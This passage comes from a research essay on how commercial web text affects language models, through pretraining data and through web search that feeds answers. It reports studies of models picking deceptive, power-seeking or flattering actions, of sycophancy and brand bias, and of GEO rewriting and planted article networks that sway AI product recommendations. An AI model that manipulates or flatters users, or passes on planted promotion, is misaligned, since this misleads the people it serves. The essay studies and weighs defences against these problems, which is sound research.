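| Listicles | 3.1 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Spam and ads | 2.2 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| User reviews | 1.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
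| Press releases and company news | 3.4 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| News articles | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Comment sections | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.6 |

The first three rows add up to 16.8 percent of the cleaned crawl, 7.4 percent after FineWeb-Edu filtering and 7.3 percent after DCLM filtering. Nearly all of the drop comes from product pages. The share of listicles barely changes, probably because a piece like "7 ways to sleep better" reads much like ordinary advice.

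These formats are an imperfect stand-in for text written for clicks. The product category includes university course descriptions, which few people would call conversion-optimized. Affiliate reviews have no category of their own, so many are probably classed as listicles, and others may be classed as personal blogs, which make up 22.9 percent of the cleaned crawl. The true share could therefore be lower or higher than 17 percent.

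A different way of sorting gives a similar answer. *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) used HPLT, a collection drawn partly from Common Crawl and partly from the Internet Archive. The English part of HPLT contains about 421 billion tokens of advertisements and commercial sites, which linguists call informational persuasion. That is about 15 percent of the total for all nine main text types, though the percentage is approximate because a page can have several labels or none.

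Advertising makes poor training material, which gives developers a reason to remove it apart from protecting users. Myntti and colleagues trained a separate small model on each type of text and gave them all the same standard tests. The model trained on persuasive text was among the weaker ones, while the model trained on opinion, a category that includes reviews and opinion blogs, came fourth. A developer guided by test scores would therefore remove the advertisements and keep the reviews, presumably including many that earn a commission.

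Wettig and colleagues found a similar split when they looked for the best mix of formats. They trained 512 very small models on random mixes and used the results to predict which mix would score best on two common tests, one of academic knowledge and one of common sense. The predicted mix had no spam or ads and less than half as many product pages as the cleaned crawl, but its share of listicles rose from 3.1 to 5.7 percent.

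Some outright marketing also gets past the classifiers. Idahl and colleagues built a model that labels documents on 18 properties, including commercial bias, and used it to check Nemotron-CC, a web collection already sorted into five quality tiers. Even the "high" tier contained documents that their model classed as heavy or pure marketing. They explain that a single quality score combines several properties, so a page written to sell can still score well if it is fluent and informative. They checked their labels against another AI model's labels rather than human judgments, and they haven't yet tested whether removing the marketing gives a better model.

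The percentages above are all for English. Idahl and colleagues also compared six other European languages, using a collection in which every language had gone through the same processing steps. Commercial bias was one of the two properties that varied most between these languages, so a filter that works tolerably in one language may leave much more sales copy in another.

### How a filter changes the share

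Some invented round numbers show how the arithmetic works. Suppose that 20 percent of a crawl is text written for clicks, and that a filter keeps 10 percent of it and 30 percent of everything else. Out of every 100 tokens, 20 were written for clicks and 2 of those survive. Of the other 80, 24 survive. The share of click-driven text in what remains is

2 / (2 + 24) = 7.7 percent.

In a finished collection of 15 trillion tokens, that would be about 1.15 trillion, or roughly a fifth as much text as the larger Olmo 3 model was pretrained on.

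The filter in this example discards 90 percent of the click-driven text, but that text's share of the data falls only from 20 to 7.7 percent because the filter also discards most of the other text. If a developer reports removing 90 percent of marketing pages, we learn little about the makeup of the remaining data unless we also know how much other text the developer removed.

The measured figures follow a similar pattern. If each classifier removed 85 percent of all text and the share in Wettig and colleagues' three formats fell from 16.8 to about 7.3 percent, each classifier must have kept roughly 7 percent of the text in those formats and 17 percent of the rest. Both rates are lower than in the invented case, but the final share is almost the same.

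The amount of such text also depends on whether the developer uses a quality classifier. The main FineWeb collection relies on rules and deduplication instead. If its mix resembled Wettig and colleagues' cleaned crawl, its 15 trillion tokens would include about 2.5 trillion in the three formats. The 1.3-trillion-token educational subset, at 7.4 percent, would have fewer than 100 billion. These are rough projections from one collection to another, but they suggest that a developer who wants as much text as possible will accept far more sales copy than one who can be more selective.

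### Upvotes as a quality filter

Some developers have used an engagement signal, popularity, to choose good text for pretraining. In 2019, OpenAI built the training set for GPT-2, an ancestor of the models in ChatGPT, from the text behind about 45 million links posted on the forum site Reddit. It used only links with at least 3 karma, Reddit's score based on upvotes and downvotes, which it took as a sign that other users had found the page worthwhile.

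The DCLM classifier uses votes less directly. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes how it works. Its examples of good text come from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of machine-written instructions and answers, and from ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The DataComp-LM team took questions from the forum with their top-scoring answers. The examples of ordinary text are random web pages. The trained classifier scores any web page by its resemblance to the good examples, whether or not anyone voted on that page.

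DataComp-LM set a modest voting requirement. The question needed a score of at least 0, the best answer a score of at least 5, and the thread at least three comments. Other projects have since adopted the recipe. *GneissWeb* (2025) uses the DataComp-LM classifier alongside one of its own, and *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) tried the same combination of OpenHermes and ExplainLikeImFive as its final filter.

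DCLM's use of votes can import click tuning or screen it out, depending on the kind of text. It clearly screens out sales pages, since few product descriptions resemble the plain explanations its filter favors. DCLM cut product pages to about a quarter of their former share, a bigger reduction than FineWeb-Edu made without votes. But DCLM left nearly three times as large a share of spam and ads as FineWeb-Edu did, and it left the share of listicles about the same.

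It also pulls in more text written for readers who can vote on it. The share of comment sections rose by half, and the share of question-and-answer forums more than tripled. Some of this may be due to format more than popularity. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) describes a classifier, trained in the same way, that gave many well-written, informative texts a zero probability of being high quality. The paper suggests that the classifier had learned to treat news articles, and other text not in question-and-answer form, as poor. In Wettig and colleagues' data, the share of news articles fell from 9.0 to 3.9 percent, which fits that explanation.

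An upvote is also, in principle, a better sign of quality than a click. People click a headline before they have seen the article, but voters in an explanation forum can read the whole answer first. GPT-2's rule was weaker in this respect because Reddit users can vote for a link without opening it, so a clickbait headline might well collect three points. Forum voters may still prefer a confident or funny answer to a correct one, so selecting by upvotes could favor text that pleases readers.

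How much of it comes through is unknown. The votes only helped choose the examples, and the classifier could learn forum vocabulary as well from low-scoring answers as from high-scoring ones. A direct test would train one classifier on the best-rated answers and another on the worst-rated answers from the same forum, then compare the pages each keeps. Nearly identical selections would show that the votes have little effect on which pages are kept.

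### The mix inside commercial assistants

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the composition of their pretraining data, so outsiders can't look up how many product pages or affiliate reviews their current models learned from. A company's general statement that it filters for quality doesn't show that few such pages remain, since both of the filters above left in text from millions of them.

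Two sources cited by Wettig and colleagues offer partial clues. Meta's report on Llama 3 briefly describes using classifiers to reduce over-represented web content. Hayase and colleagues inferred the mix of a private training set from its tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. A tokenizer reflects which letter combinations were common in the text used to build it, so researchers can use it to estimate roughly how much of that text was, say, computer code. This method is much less likely to distinguish a mattress advertisement from a mattress review, because both are ordinary English prose.

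For a commercial model, then, 7 percent of the web text is only a reasonable guess. A company might get well below that by filtering out commercially biased text, which it could do with Idahl and colleagues' labels, or by buying more books and journalism. It might also exceed 7 percent if it relaxed its filters to get enough text for a larger model. Even a low share would give the model a huge number of examples of writing meant to get clicks. Experiments would be needed to find out how those examples affect an assistant's behavior.

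## Does pretraining on such text change how an assistant behaves?

The text a model is trained on can change how it behaves as an assistant. One team gave finished assistants extra training on popular tweets, and another pretrained models from scratch on different amounts of writing about AI. Both found changes in behavior that partly survived later training. Neither team varied the amount of sales copy, such as product pages or affiliate reviews, so we can only infer its effect from these experiments and from tests of finished assistants.

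### Extra training on popular tweets

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested whether "junk" social media posts damage a language model. They sorted a million public Twitter posts once by engagement and once by quality.

In the engagement sorting, a junk post was under 30 tokens long and had more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes, which put it in the top 3 percent for popularity. The comparison posts were over 100 tokens long and had no engagement. In the quality sorting, GPT-4o-mini labeled a post junk if it contained, for example, conspiracy theories, clickbait or spam-like promotion. Its labels agreed with those of three human annotators 76 percent of the time.

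The team then trained four models, with 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights, to predict the next token in these posts, which is called continued pretraining. Each training set held 1.22 million tokens, and the share of junk ranged from 0 to 100 percent across the sets. The models went through each set three times. Afterwards, the team trained them on 5,000 example answers to restore their ability to follow instructions.

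The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B, the model that changed most. The starting model received the example answers but no posts. All scores run from 0 to 100.

| Test | Starting model | Long, ignored posts | Short, popular posts | High-quality posts | Low-quality posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, reasoning step by step | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 | 76.6 | 67.7 |
| Finding information in long texts | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 | 93.8 | 86.2 |
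| Harmful answers (lower is better) | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 | 83.8 | 84.4 |
| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 | 25.8 | 46.1 |
| Narcissism | 33.5 | 21.9 | 47.0 | 24.2 | 20.9 |

Short, popular posts did the most damage on every test. The science score fell each time their share rose, from 72.1 with none to 71.2, 69.3, 64.1 and 57.2. When posts were sorted by quality instead, this score fell only when the training set was all junk, not when it was 80 percent junk.

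The personality scores, which come from a multiple-choice test, are the least convincing part of the evidence. Training on long, unpopular posts alone raised Llama's psychopathy score from 2.2 to 39.7, so a large part of the increase is not due to popularity. In the two larger Qwen models, the score stayed below 3 even after training only on engagement junk, and those models lost only about 4 points on the science questions.

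### Popularity, shortness or low quality

The engagement sorting selects posts that are both popular and short, so Xing and colleagues repeated the Llama experiment with each property separately. Training on popular posts of any length lowered the science score by 16.6 points compared with training on ignored posts, while training on short posts lowered it by 10.0 points compared with training on long ones. Short posts lowered scores on tasks involving long texts more than popular posts did (16.9 points against 13.7), and they also increased harmful answers more (28.6 against 6.4).

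The training text did not include like counts, so popularity could have affected the model only through the posts' wording. The short, popular posts were angrier and more negative than the long, ignored ones, which fits Milli and colleagues' finding that an engagement-ranked feed contains more anger. Most of the wrong answers on the science test came when a model skipped the reasoning and just stated an answer. This seems to come from training on tweets, which rarely include the steps behind a conclusion.

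Low quality had a smaller effect than engagement, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The engagement groups were posts from opposite extremes, while the quality groups were split by a single judgment that human annotators disputed about a quarter of the time, so a sharper split by quality might have shown more damage.

Two further controls suggest that much of the damage came from training on tweets in general. After training on randomly chosen posts, few of which were popular, Llama scored 76.4 on long texts and 83.1 for harmful answers. On both tests, that is about 70 percent of the way from its score with long, ignored posts to its score with short, popular ones. On the science questions, Llama did no worse with random posts than with C4, a general collection of web text (66.8 against 66.6), but it scored about 9 points lower with short, popular posts than with random ones. Selecting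 for engagement does seem to make tweets worse training material, at least for this model, but by less than the main comparison suggests.

### What later training repaired

Xing and colleagues tried to undo the damage by increasing the number of example answers from 5,000 to 50,000, which together contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. This helped more than further training on clean web text. But the best repaired models were still 17.3 points below the starting model on the science questions, 9 points below it on long texts and 17.4 points worse on harmful answers.

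The extra training, rather than the junk, caused some of this remaining gap. The model trained on long, ignored posts was 5.1, 4.2 and 6.6 points worse than the starting model. Subtracting those figures leaves roughly 12, 5 and 11 points attributable to the junk, although the two models did not receive the same amount of repair. Fifty thousand examples is also very few by current standards, since the Olmo 3 recipe has more than two million.

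The experiment differs from ordinary pretraining on the open web in order and concentration, so it may not show what such pretraining would do. The four models were already finished assistants, and training on the tweets partly overwrote their post-training, whereas a developer normally pretrains first and corrects afterwards. The 1.22 million tokens are a tiny amount compared with Olmo 3's 5.5 trillion, but in the most extreme condition they were all junk and came near the end of training. In a normal pretraining run, they would be mixed with textbooks, code and other text.

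The size of the effect also depended on the learning rate, which controls how much each error changes the weights. When the team cut it to a tenth of its usual value, the gap on long texts between models trained on junk posts and models trained on comparison posts shrank from 18.7 to 4.3 points. A much larger model, Llama 3 70B, lost 5 points on the science questions without step-by-step reasoning, but that loss is relative to the untouched model rather than to one trained on other posts. Xing and colleagues say they aren't simulating pretraining from scratch.

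The study is good evidence that engagement-selected text can make a model perform worse on tasks. It isn't evidence that such text gives a model the goal of getting engagement, because none of the tests measured whether the models tried to sell, flatter or keep someone talking.

### Imitating an advertisement or thinking like one

People disagree about whether a model can acquire such a goal from pretraining text. On one view, a pretrained model learns which text belongs in which setting, so learning to write mattress advertisements wouldn't make it more likely to promote products when it continues a medical article. Post-training then teaches it how an assistant answers, and sales copy in the pretraining data would matter only when a user asks for sales copy.

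The opposing view is that pretraining leaves tendencies that post-training hides but does not remove. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Ji and colleagues in which language models resisted further training and reverted to behavior learned in pretraining. Xing and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which manipulating 0.1 percent of the pretraining data implanted behavior that persisted through post-training. That experiment was a deliberate attack using text designed to push the model in one direction, whereas real sales pages promote many different products and competing sellers, such as rival mattress shops, contradict each other.

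The two views agree about most situations but differ when a user's request resembles a commercial page and post-training has provided few examples of how to handle it. A question about which mattress suits a bad back may be such a case, since most web pages that answer it were written to sell mattresses.

### Pretraining on stories about AI

Tice and colleagues tested these views more directly than anyone else discussed here, because they controlled their models' training data from the start. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens of mostly web text and varied only the material about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text. For another, they replaced most documents that mentioned AI with other text. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus about 1 percent machine-written documents about AI systems in difficult situations. The AI systems misbehaved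 in one model's documents and behaved well in the other's.

The team then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios. In each scenario, the model chose between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving people, seeking power or flattering a user. The machine-written documents covered only some of these situations. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

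| Pretraining text | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI misbehaving | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same post-training, which closely followed the first two steps of the Olmo 3 recipe, training on example answers and direct preference optimization. With a system prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model pretrained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time in the situations that the documents covered, compared with 9 percent for the model pretrained with good examples. This supports the second view, because the effect of a small difference in pretraining data persisted after training on more than two million example conversations.

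The model trained on documents about misbehaving AI is harder to fit into that view, because after post-training it behaved better than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may more easily remove bad behavior that a model has learned to represent clearly. If that is right, filtering manipulative sales copy out of the pretraining data could make an assistant's behavior worse. But when they added the misbehavior documents only late in training, some of the resulting models still behaved worse after post-training.

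Timing mattered for the good examples too. When they were added only in a short final stage of pretraining, with about a tenth as many tokens, the finished model chose misaligned actions 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent when they were included throughout. Developers who want to limit the influence of sales copy might therefore get most of the benefit by strictly screening the data for the last stage, where they already tend to use their best data.

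There are good reasons not to apply these percentages to advertising. The documents described what AI assistants do, which made them directly relevant to a model that had just been told it was one, whereas a web page selling mattresses contains nothing about AI. The closest commercial equivalent may be published predictions that chatbots will push their owners' products. These could have a similar effect, but nobody has tested this. The post-training also concentrated on dangerous requests and toxic content rather than on deception or power-seeking, so those who think post-training sets the default can fairly reply that this was not a proper test of their view. The team trained each model only once and tested it with multiple-choice questions, which show what a model selects rather than what it would do in a long conversation.

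### Finding the stage where a habit begins

A method that takes fewer resources is to compare a base model (pretrained but not post-trained) with the assistant made from it. Researchers have done this most thoroughly for sycophancy.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two forms of sycophancy with different origins. When a prompt contained somebody's claim about the answer, base models already leaned towards it, and they leaned further when the source was more credible. Post-training mostly strengthened this tendency. When a user objected without giving a reason, base models largely kept their answers, but all the post-trained models gave theirs up more often than their base versions did.

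*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reached a compatible result by examining attention heads, small model components that move information from one part of the input to another. The ten heads that contributed most to carrying a user's stated opinion into the answer already did this in the base model, but their average effect more than doubled after post-training, from 0.051 to 0.116.

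These comparisons show that pretraining may supply a habit that post-training then strengthens, so a habit need not come from only one stage. They can't show which pretraining text is responsible. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), which follows 30 families of models through 741 intermediate versions, cites work on Olmo 2 in which the tendency to follow a suggested answer appeared within the first few billion tokens. A habit that appears so early probably doesn't depend on text as specific as advertising, because following a claim made earlier in a text helps predict almost any text.

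### Shop pages with tricks nobody ordered

Online shops are the most obvious place to look for habits an assistant might learn from commercial text. A "dark pattern" is a design feature that steers people into acting against their own interests, such as a subscription that is easy to start and hard to cancel.

In *Deception at Scale* (2025), Chen, Shen and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-V3 to write the code for 15 common parts of an online shop, such as a shopping cart or a membership form. Trained annotators checked all 1,080 of the resulting components. When the prompt mentioned neither business goals nor usability, 52.5 percent of the components contained at least one dark pattern. The figure rose to 68.3 percent when the prompt listed business goals, including a higher conversion rate, and fell only to 46.7 percent when it listed principles of good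 usability.

Some examples clearly work against the customer, such as a membership cancellation page that offered only a button to pause the membership, and several shopping carts with no way to remove an item. Others are milder, such as a bright red button or a sign-up form without a privacy policy, so a stricter definition would give a lower total. According to Chen and colleagues, an earlier study by Krauß and colleagues had 20 people make shop pages with ChatGPT, and every page contained a dark pattern. But those participants asked ChatGPT for more purchases or newsletter sign-ups, so their prompts are closer to the business condition.

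Pretraining could explain the dark patterns in the generated pages, since the web is full of them. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), a crawl of about 11,000 shopping sites, found companies that sold shops software for them, including a plugin advertised as able to create fake orders. But the mix of patterns in the generated pages doesn't closely match the mix on real sites. Social pressure, such as low-stock warnings, made up 91 percent of the dark patterns in the 2019 crawl and 14 percent of those in Chen and colleagues' pages. Visual steering and hidden information together made up 6 percent in the crawl and 63 percent in the generated pages.

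Part of the mismatch comes from the method. Chen and colleagues asked for single parts of a page, which leave little room for customer endorsements, and they also counted tricks that appeared only in the models' explanations of their designs. The rest may reflect where the models learned these tricks. Cleaned web pages keep a shop's wording but not its design, so if models had learned mainly from them, they should use invented urgency most. A preference for prominent buttons could instead come from code collections and design tutorials, or from post-training in which raters preferred eye-catching pages.

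The prompt also asked for something that would "closely resemble a real-world e-commerce website." A model that copies the practices of real shops is then doing roughly what it was told, as the first view would predict, but a shop owner who wanted an honest page still doesn't get one.

To find out which training stage is responsible, researchers could give a base model and the finished assistant the same opening lines of a membership page's code and let each write the rest. Similar rates of dark patterns would point to pretraining, and a higher rate in the finished assistant would point to post-training. The prompt would have to be code rather than a chat request, because base models have not learned to follow instructions in a chat.

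### Manipulation in conversation

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral for dark patterns, using 660 prompts written to provoke six kinds of bad behavior. Three of the tested models judged the answers, and human experts checked samples of their judgments. On average, the judges found the behavior in 48 percent of the conversations, with individual models ranging from 30 to 61 percent. Because the prompts were deliberately provocative, these rates are weak evidence of how often ordinary users meet such behavior. The models also date from 2024 or earlier.

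The six categories probably don't share a cause. The judges found "sneaking," which means changing the meaning of a text while summarizing or rephrasing it, in 79 percent of the relevant conversations. A model could do that simply by being inaccurate. One would expect a model trained on human-written text to claim to be human or to have feelings. Post-training seems able to suppress such claims, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet made them in 1 percent of cases and Mixtral 8x7B in 76 percent. Almost all the models often encouraged the user to see the chatbot as a friend, with an average rate of 77 percent. This could come from friendly conversations in the pretraining data or from raters who liked warm answers.

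Brand bias, making the developer's own products look good, seems the most commercial of DarkBench's six categories. GPT-4 showed it in 64 percent of cases and Mistral 7B in 1 percent. Kran and colleagues say that some models are "explicitly designed to favor their developers' products," but their test can't show whether the bias was designed. The web contains far more discussion of ChatGPT than of Mistral's models, so a neutral developer that pretrained on it might also end up with a model that recommends ChatGPT. DarkBench would count that as brand bias in GPT-4 but not in Mistral 7B, because it only looks for favoritism towards a model's own developer.

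Researchers could settle this fairly easily for open models by recording which company each model favors before and after post-training. If base models from every developer favor ChatGPT, that preference comes from the web. If each model favors its own developer only after post-training, the developer's choices are the better explanation, whether or not anyone intended the result.

Kran and colleagues also found that models from the same company behave alike, and they connect this with the company's values. But as they acknowledge, these models probably share pretraining data as well as post-training methods. Changes between releases are slightly more informative. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer GPT and Claude models almost never agree to argue for extreme positions, while Gemini 3 Pro nearly always does.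 All three companies draw on much the same public web, so post-training probably accounts for most of that difference. *DarkBench+* (Liu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) ran an extended benchmark on nearly 40 models, but testing finished models can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training, however many models are included.

### An experiment on sales copy itself

Comparing base and finished models would show when a commercial habit appears. To show that sales copy caused it, researchers would have to change the copy in the pretraining data, as Tice and colleagues changed the stories about AI. Most of the tools for this exist. Researchers could use Wettig and colleagues' labels to find the product pages, listicles and advertisements in a pretraining collection, then pretrain one model with those pages and one without. They could give both models the same post-training and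 ask them about back pain, mattresses and shop pages. At the model size Tice and colleagues used, each pretraining run takes about 20,000 hours on an H100 graphics processor, which is expensive for a university but a small expense for a large AI company.

Deleting the pages, however, would remove product information along with the sales language. A model trained on little text about mattresses would recommend fewer of them for that reason alone. A better test would have another model rewrite each page in neutral language while keeping its facts, so that the original and rewritten collections differed only in how promotional they were.

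## Can pages written to win customers sway answers as they are given?

Many assistants search the web while they answer, so a sales page can affect an answer even if it was never in the assistant's training data. Researchers can test this by rewriting a page and asking the same question again. Their experiments show that wording can change which product an assistant recommends, but the size of the effect varies enormously with the model and the set-up.

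### From a question to a recommendation

If an assistant searches the web when someone asks which mattress suits a bad back, a language model typically turns the question into several simpler queries, and a search engine returns a ranked list of pages for each. Software puts the text of the top pages, or summaries of them, into the model's input, and the model writes an answer with links to some of the pages. *GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023) described this sequence, based on Microsoft's Bing Chat. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026) treats every step as partly random, so the same question can bring up different pages an hour later.

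The mattress shop's page therefore has to rank highly enough in the search engine for the model to read it, and its text then has to influence the model's answer. The second step may be easier than it sounds, because the model can't test the mattress and, if the product is new, may have no information about it beyond the claims on pages like this one.

### The first experiments on optimized pages

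Generative engine optimization (GEO) is the practice of writing pages so that AI systems cite or recommend them. Aggarwal and colleagues named the practice and ran the first large test of it. For each of 1,000 questions, they gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the top five Google results and had a language model rewrite one of the pages in nine ways. They measured how much of the answer's text cited that page, giving more weight to sentences near the top.

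An unchanged page accounted for 19.3 percent of the answer on average. Adding quotations raised this to 27.2 percent, and adding statistics raised it to 25.2 percent. Repeating search keywords, an old trick for ranking higher in search engines, lowered it to 17.7 percent. The popular claim that generative engine optimization (GEO) raises visibility by "up to 40%" comes from the result for quotations, a relative increase of about 41 percent.

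Martinez points out that the claim is narrow. The page was already among the five that the model read, so the test doesn't show that rewriting helps an assistant find a page. Nobody measured clicks or purchases, or strictly checked that the added statistics were true. Visibility in this test is also a share of a fixed total. When Aggarwal and colleagues added citations to all five pages at once, the page that Google had ranked fifth gained 115 percent and the top page lost 30 percent.

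Later researchers found little benefit from rewriting pages. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *C-SEO Bench*, tried nine rewriting methods on six kinds of content, including retail products, books and news, and measured whether the answer cited the page earlier than before. With GPT-4o-mini, only 3 of the 54 combinations gave a statistically significant improvement, and with Claude 3.5 Haiku none did. The best method for retail products, adding a summary at the top of the page, moved a product up 0.36 places on average. Placing an unedited page first in the model's input moved it up 2.77 places.

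The findings disagree partly because they use different measures, since a page can fill more of an answer without appearing any earlier in it. But the comparison with position suggests that the mattress shop should spend its money on ordinary search ranking instead. Puerto and colleagues also found that the gains shrank as more competitors used the same method.

All of these rewrites followed general advice, such as "add statistics". *E-GEO* (2025) instead uses an automatic search to find better rewriting instructions by trial and error, much as Upworthy did with its headlines. On 13,746 shopping queries matched with Amazon listings, the instructions it found beat all fifteen hand-written strategies by a wide margin.

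### Tests on current assistants

Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, tested optimized pages on assistants that people use now. They invented 80 brands and published six versions of one product for each, with identical specifications and nearly identical prices. One version had plain text from a template, and each of the other five had text produced by a different GEO method. The team gave the six links to ChatGPT (running GPT-6), Gemini 3.6 Thinking and Grok, and asked each assistant to rank the products.

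Text written with CORE, a method that repeatedly revises text using a model's rankings as feedback, ranked first for 76 percent of brands on ChatGPT, 68 percent on Grok and 66 percent on Gemini, compared with 17 percent expected by chance. Wording alone can evidently change which product a model ranks first when the products are otherwise the same.

A real seller should expect weaker results. Three of the paper's authors helped develop CORE, and the last rounds of CORE's tuning used rankings from ChatGPT. The method rewrote customer reviews as well as the product description, which an honest shop can't do. The assistants also didn't have to find the pages. When ChatGPT received only a link to the brand's page and had to open the products from there, CORE's share of first places fell from 76 to 46 percent.

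The order of the links mattered too. With equal prices, CORE won 82.5 percent of the time on Gemini when the links were in random order, but only 24 and 29 percent in two fixed orders. CORE's page was last in one of these orders and first in the other, so its own position can't explain the drop. Gemini's rankings may be unstable.

Text that wins with one model can also lose with another. Claude Sonnet 5.5 put CORE first for only 3 percent of brands and usually ranked it last. It most often put the plain original first. Claude received the product texts directly instead of reading them on the web, but so did GPT-4o and DeepSeek, which favored CORE, so the format doesn't explain Claude's rankings.

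### What sways a shopping agent

Some assistants choose what to buy as well as recommending products. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop to study such agents. Each screen showed eight Amazon listings in two rows of four, and the agent had to pick one for a typical customer. For each of eight product types, the team generated 500 screens with random positions, labels, prices and ratings to estimate how each affected the agent's choice.

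The analysis gives every product a score U, which depends on these features, and sets the probability that the agent chooses product j at

exp(Uⱼ) / (exp(U₁) + … + exp(U₈)).

The table shows what this formula implies for a product that the agent would otherwise choose 10 percent of the time.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | 27% | 24% | 14% |
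| First column instead of fourth | 8% | 25% | 8% |
| "Overall Pick" label from the shop | 24% | 20% | 43% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| Price lower by 10 percent | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| "Sponsored" label | 9% | 8% | 8% |

The agents' responses to price and ratings are sensible, but a product's place on the screen has nothing to do with its quality. For all three models, being in the top row raised a product's chance of being chosen more than a 10 percent discount did. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and the bias remained when they received a plain list of product data with no screen. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top.

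The "Sponsored" label made every model less likely to choose a product. An advertiser may still benefit overall, because sponsorship often buys a place in the top row. But the penalty gives sellers a reason to prefer unlabeled promotion.

To test wording, Allouah and colleagues showed another language model the competing products and how often the agent chose each, then asked it to improve one description without inventing features. The product's share of choices rose on average by 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. Three quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect, but one phone cover gained 23.6 points with Gemini. A seller who can cheaply try many descriptions needs only one that works. However, these are 2025 models, and the shop had no detailed product pages for them to read.

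### Paid articles outside the laboratory

For *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a Chinese GEO vendor. They traced the accounts that published the articles, then searched for other accounts promoting the same clients. They found a network of accounts on three Chinese platforms. The 1,985 accounts they analyzed had published about 466,000 articles that appeared to be paid promotion.

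These accounts have few followers. The median one on Bilibili, a Chinese video platform that also hosts articles, had nine. Listicles grew from 16 percent of the promotional articles on the network's main Bilibili accounts in 2024 to 57 percent in 2025, while Chinese assistants were adding web search. The articles are therefore probably aimed more at search engines and assistants than at human readers.

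The team asked nine Chinese and American assistants the kinds of shopping questions that the articles target. Accounts in the network had written 4.5 percent of the 1,580 pages that the assistants cited. Pages that named the relevant client made up 20 percent, but these include genuine coverage. The network's accounts supplied 18 percent of the pages cited by Wenxin, from the Chinese search company Baidu, and none of those cited by ChatGPT. On a second set of questions, answers named the network's clients 52 percent of the time and the leading brands in the same categories 68 percent of the time.

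In one case, Wenxin ranked road-bike makers as "one king and four queens", with a client of the network as king. The network had been spreading this ranking, and Wenxin cited an article from one of the network's accounts. Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion.

These figures don't prove that the articles caused the recommendations. Some clients are well known anyway, and clients with more articles did not appear in more answers. A Chinese consumer-rights broadcast in March 2026 is better evidence of cause, though it is only a television report. According to Tang and colleagues, it showed a GEO service getting major assistants, within days, to recommend a product that did not exist.

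GEO agencies advertise their services as a reliable way to get into AI answers, but their success figures are weak evidence because an agency can choose which clients and questions to report, and it profits from good results. Comparing answers before and after an agency's work is also unreliable. Martinez cites measurements by Schulte and colleagues on four AI search engines. Of all the sources an engine cited for a question on either of two days, only about 34 to 42 percent appeared on both. An agency that asks once before its campaign and once after will therefore often see a change even if it has done nothing. None of the 45 studies Martinez reviewed, up to July 2026, showed a lasting effect across platforms on whether assistants find a page or whether users buy.

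### Which defences work

Checking that the cited pages support an answer's claims catches misquotation, but it does not catch an answer that accurately repeats a planted article.

Developers could also check a page's claims against an independent source. Kong and colleagues used an automatic checker to compare numbers in the rewritten descriptions with the products' specifications. It flagged 86 of 400 descriptions, including all 80 from the method that adds statistics, which produced claims such as an "18% improvement in heat retention". Moving the flagged products to the bottom of the rankings left that method with no first places. But CORE's share of first places on ChatGPT rose from 82.5 to 86.3 percent, because only one of its descriptions had a flagged number. The checker also needs a trustworthy specification, which is often missing on the open web.

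Filtering out the typical format of paid articles would probably not work for long. The March broadcast used ranked lists as its example. By September 2026, titles promising a ranking had fallen to 18 percent of the promotional articles on the network's main Bilibili accounts, from 50 percent in December 2025, as other formats took over. Tang and colleagues therefore advise developers to look at who publishes a page. If fifty accounts post about the same mattress in the same week, an assistant should count them as one source. This sounds right, but they haven't tested it on an assistant.

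Users can help a little by stating what they want. When Allouah and colleagues told shopping agents to prioritize price, the "Overall Pick" label lost much of its influence. Independent information also helps. When asked about a stock-advice company that the network promotes, assistants mentioned the company's regulatory penalty in 19 of 25 answers.

All of these results come from outside researchers, who can't see which filters a company applies before a page reaches its model. ChatGPT's low figures in the Chinese study could be due to good filtering or to a search index that contains few pages from those platforms.

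### One answer at a time

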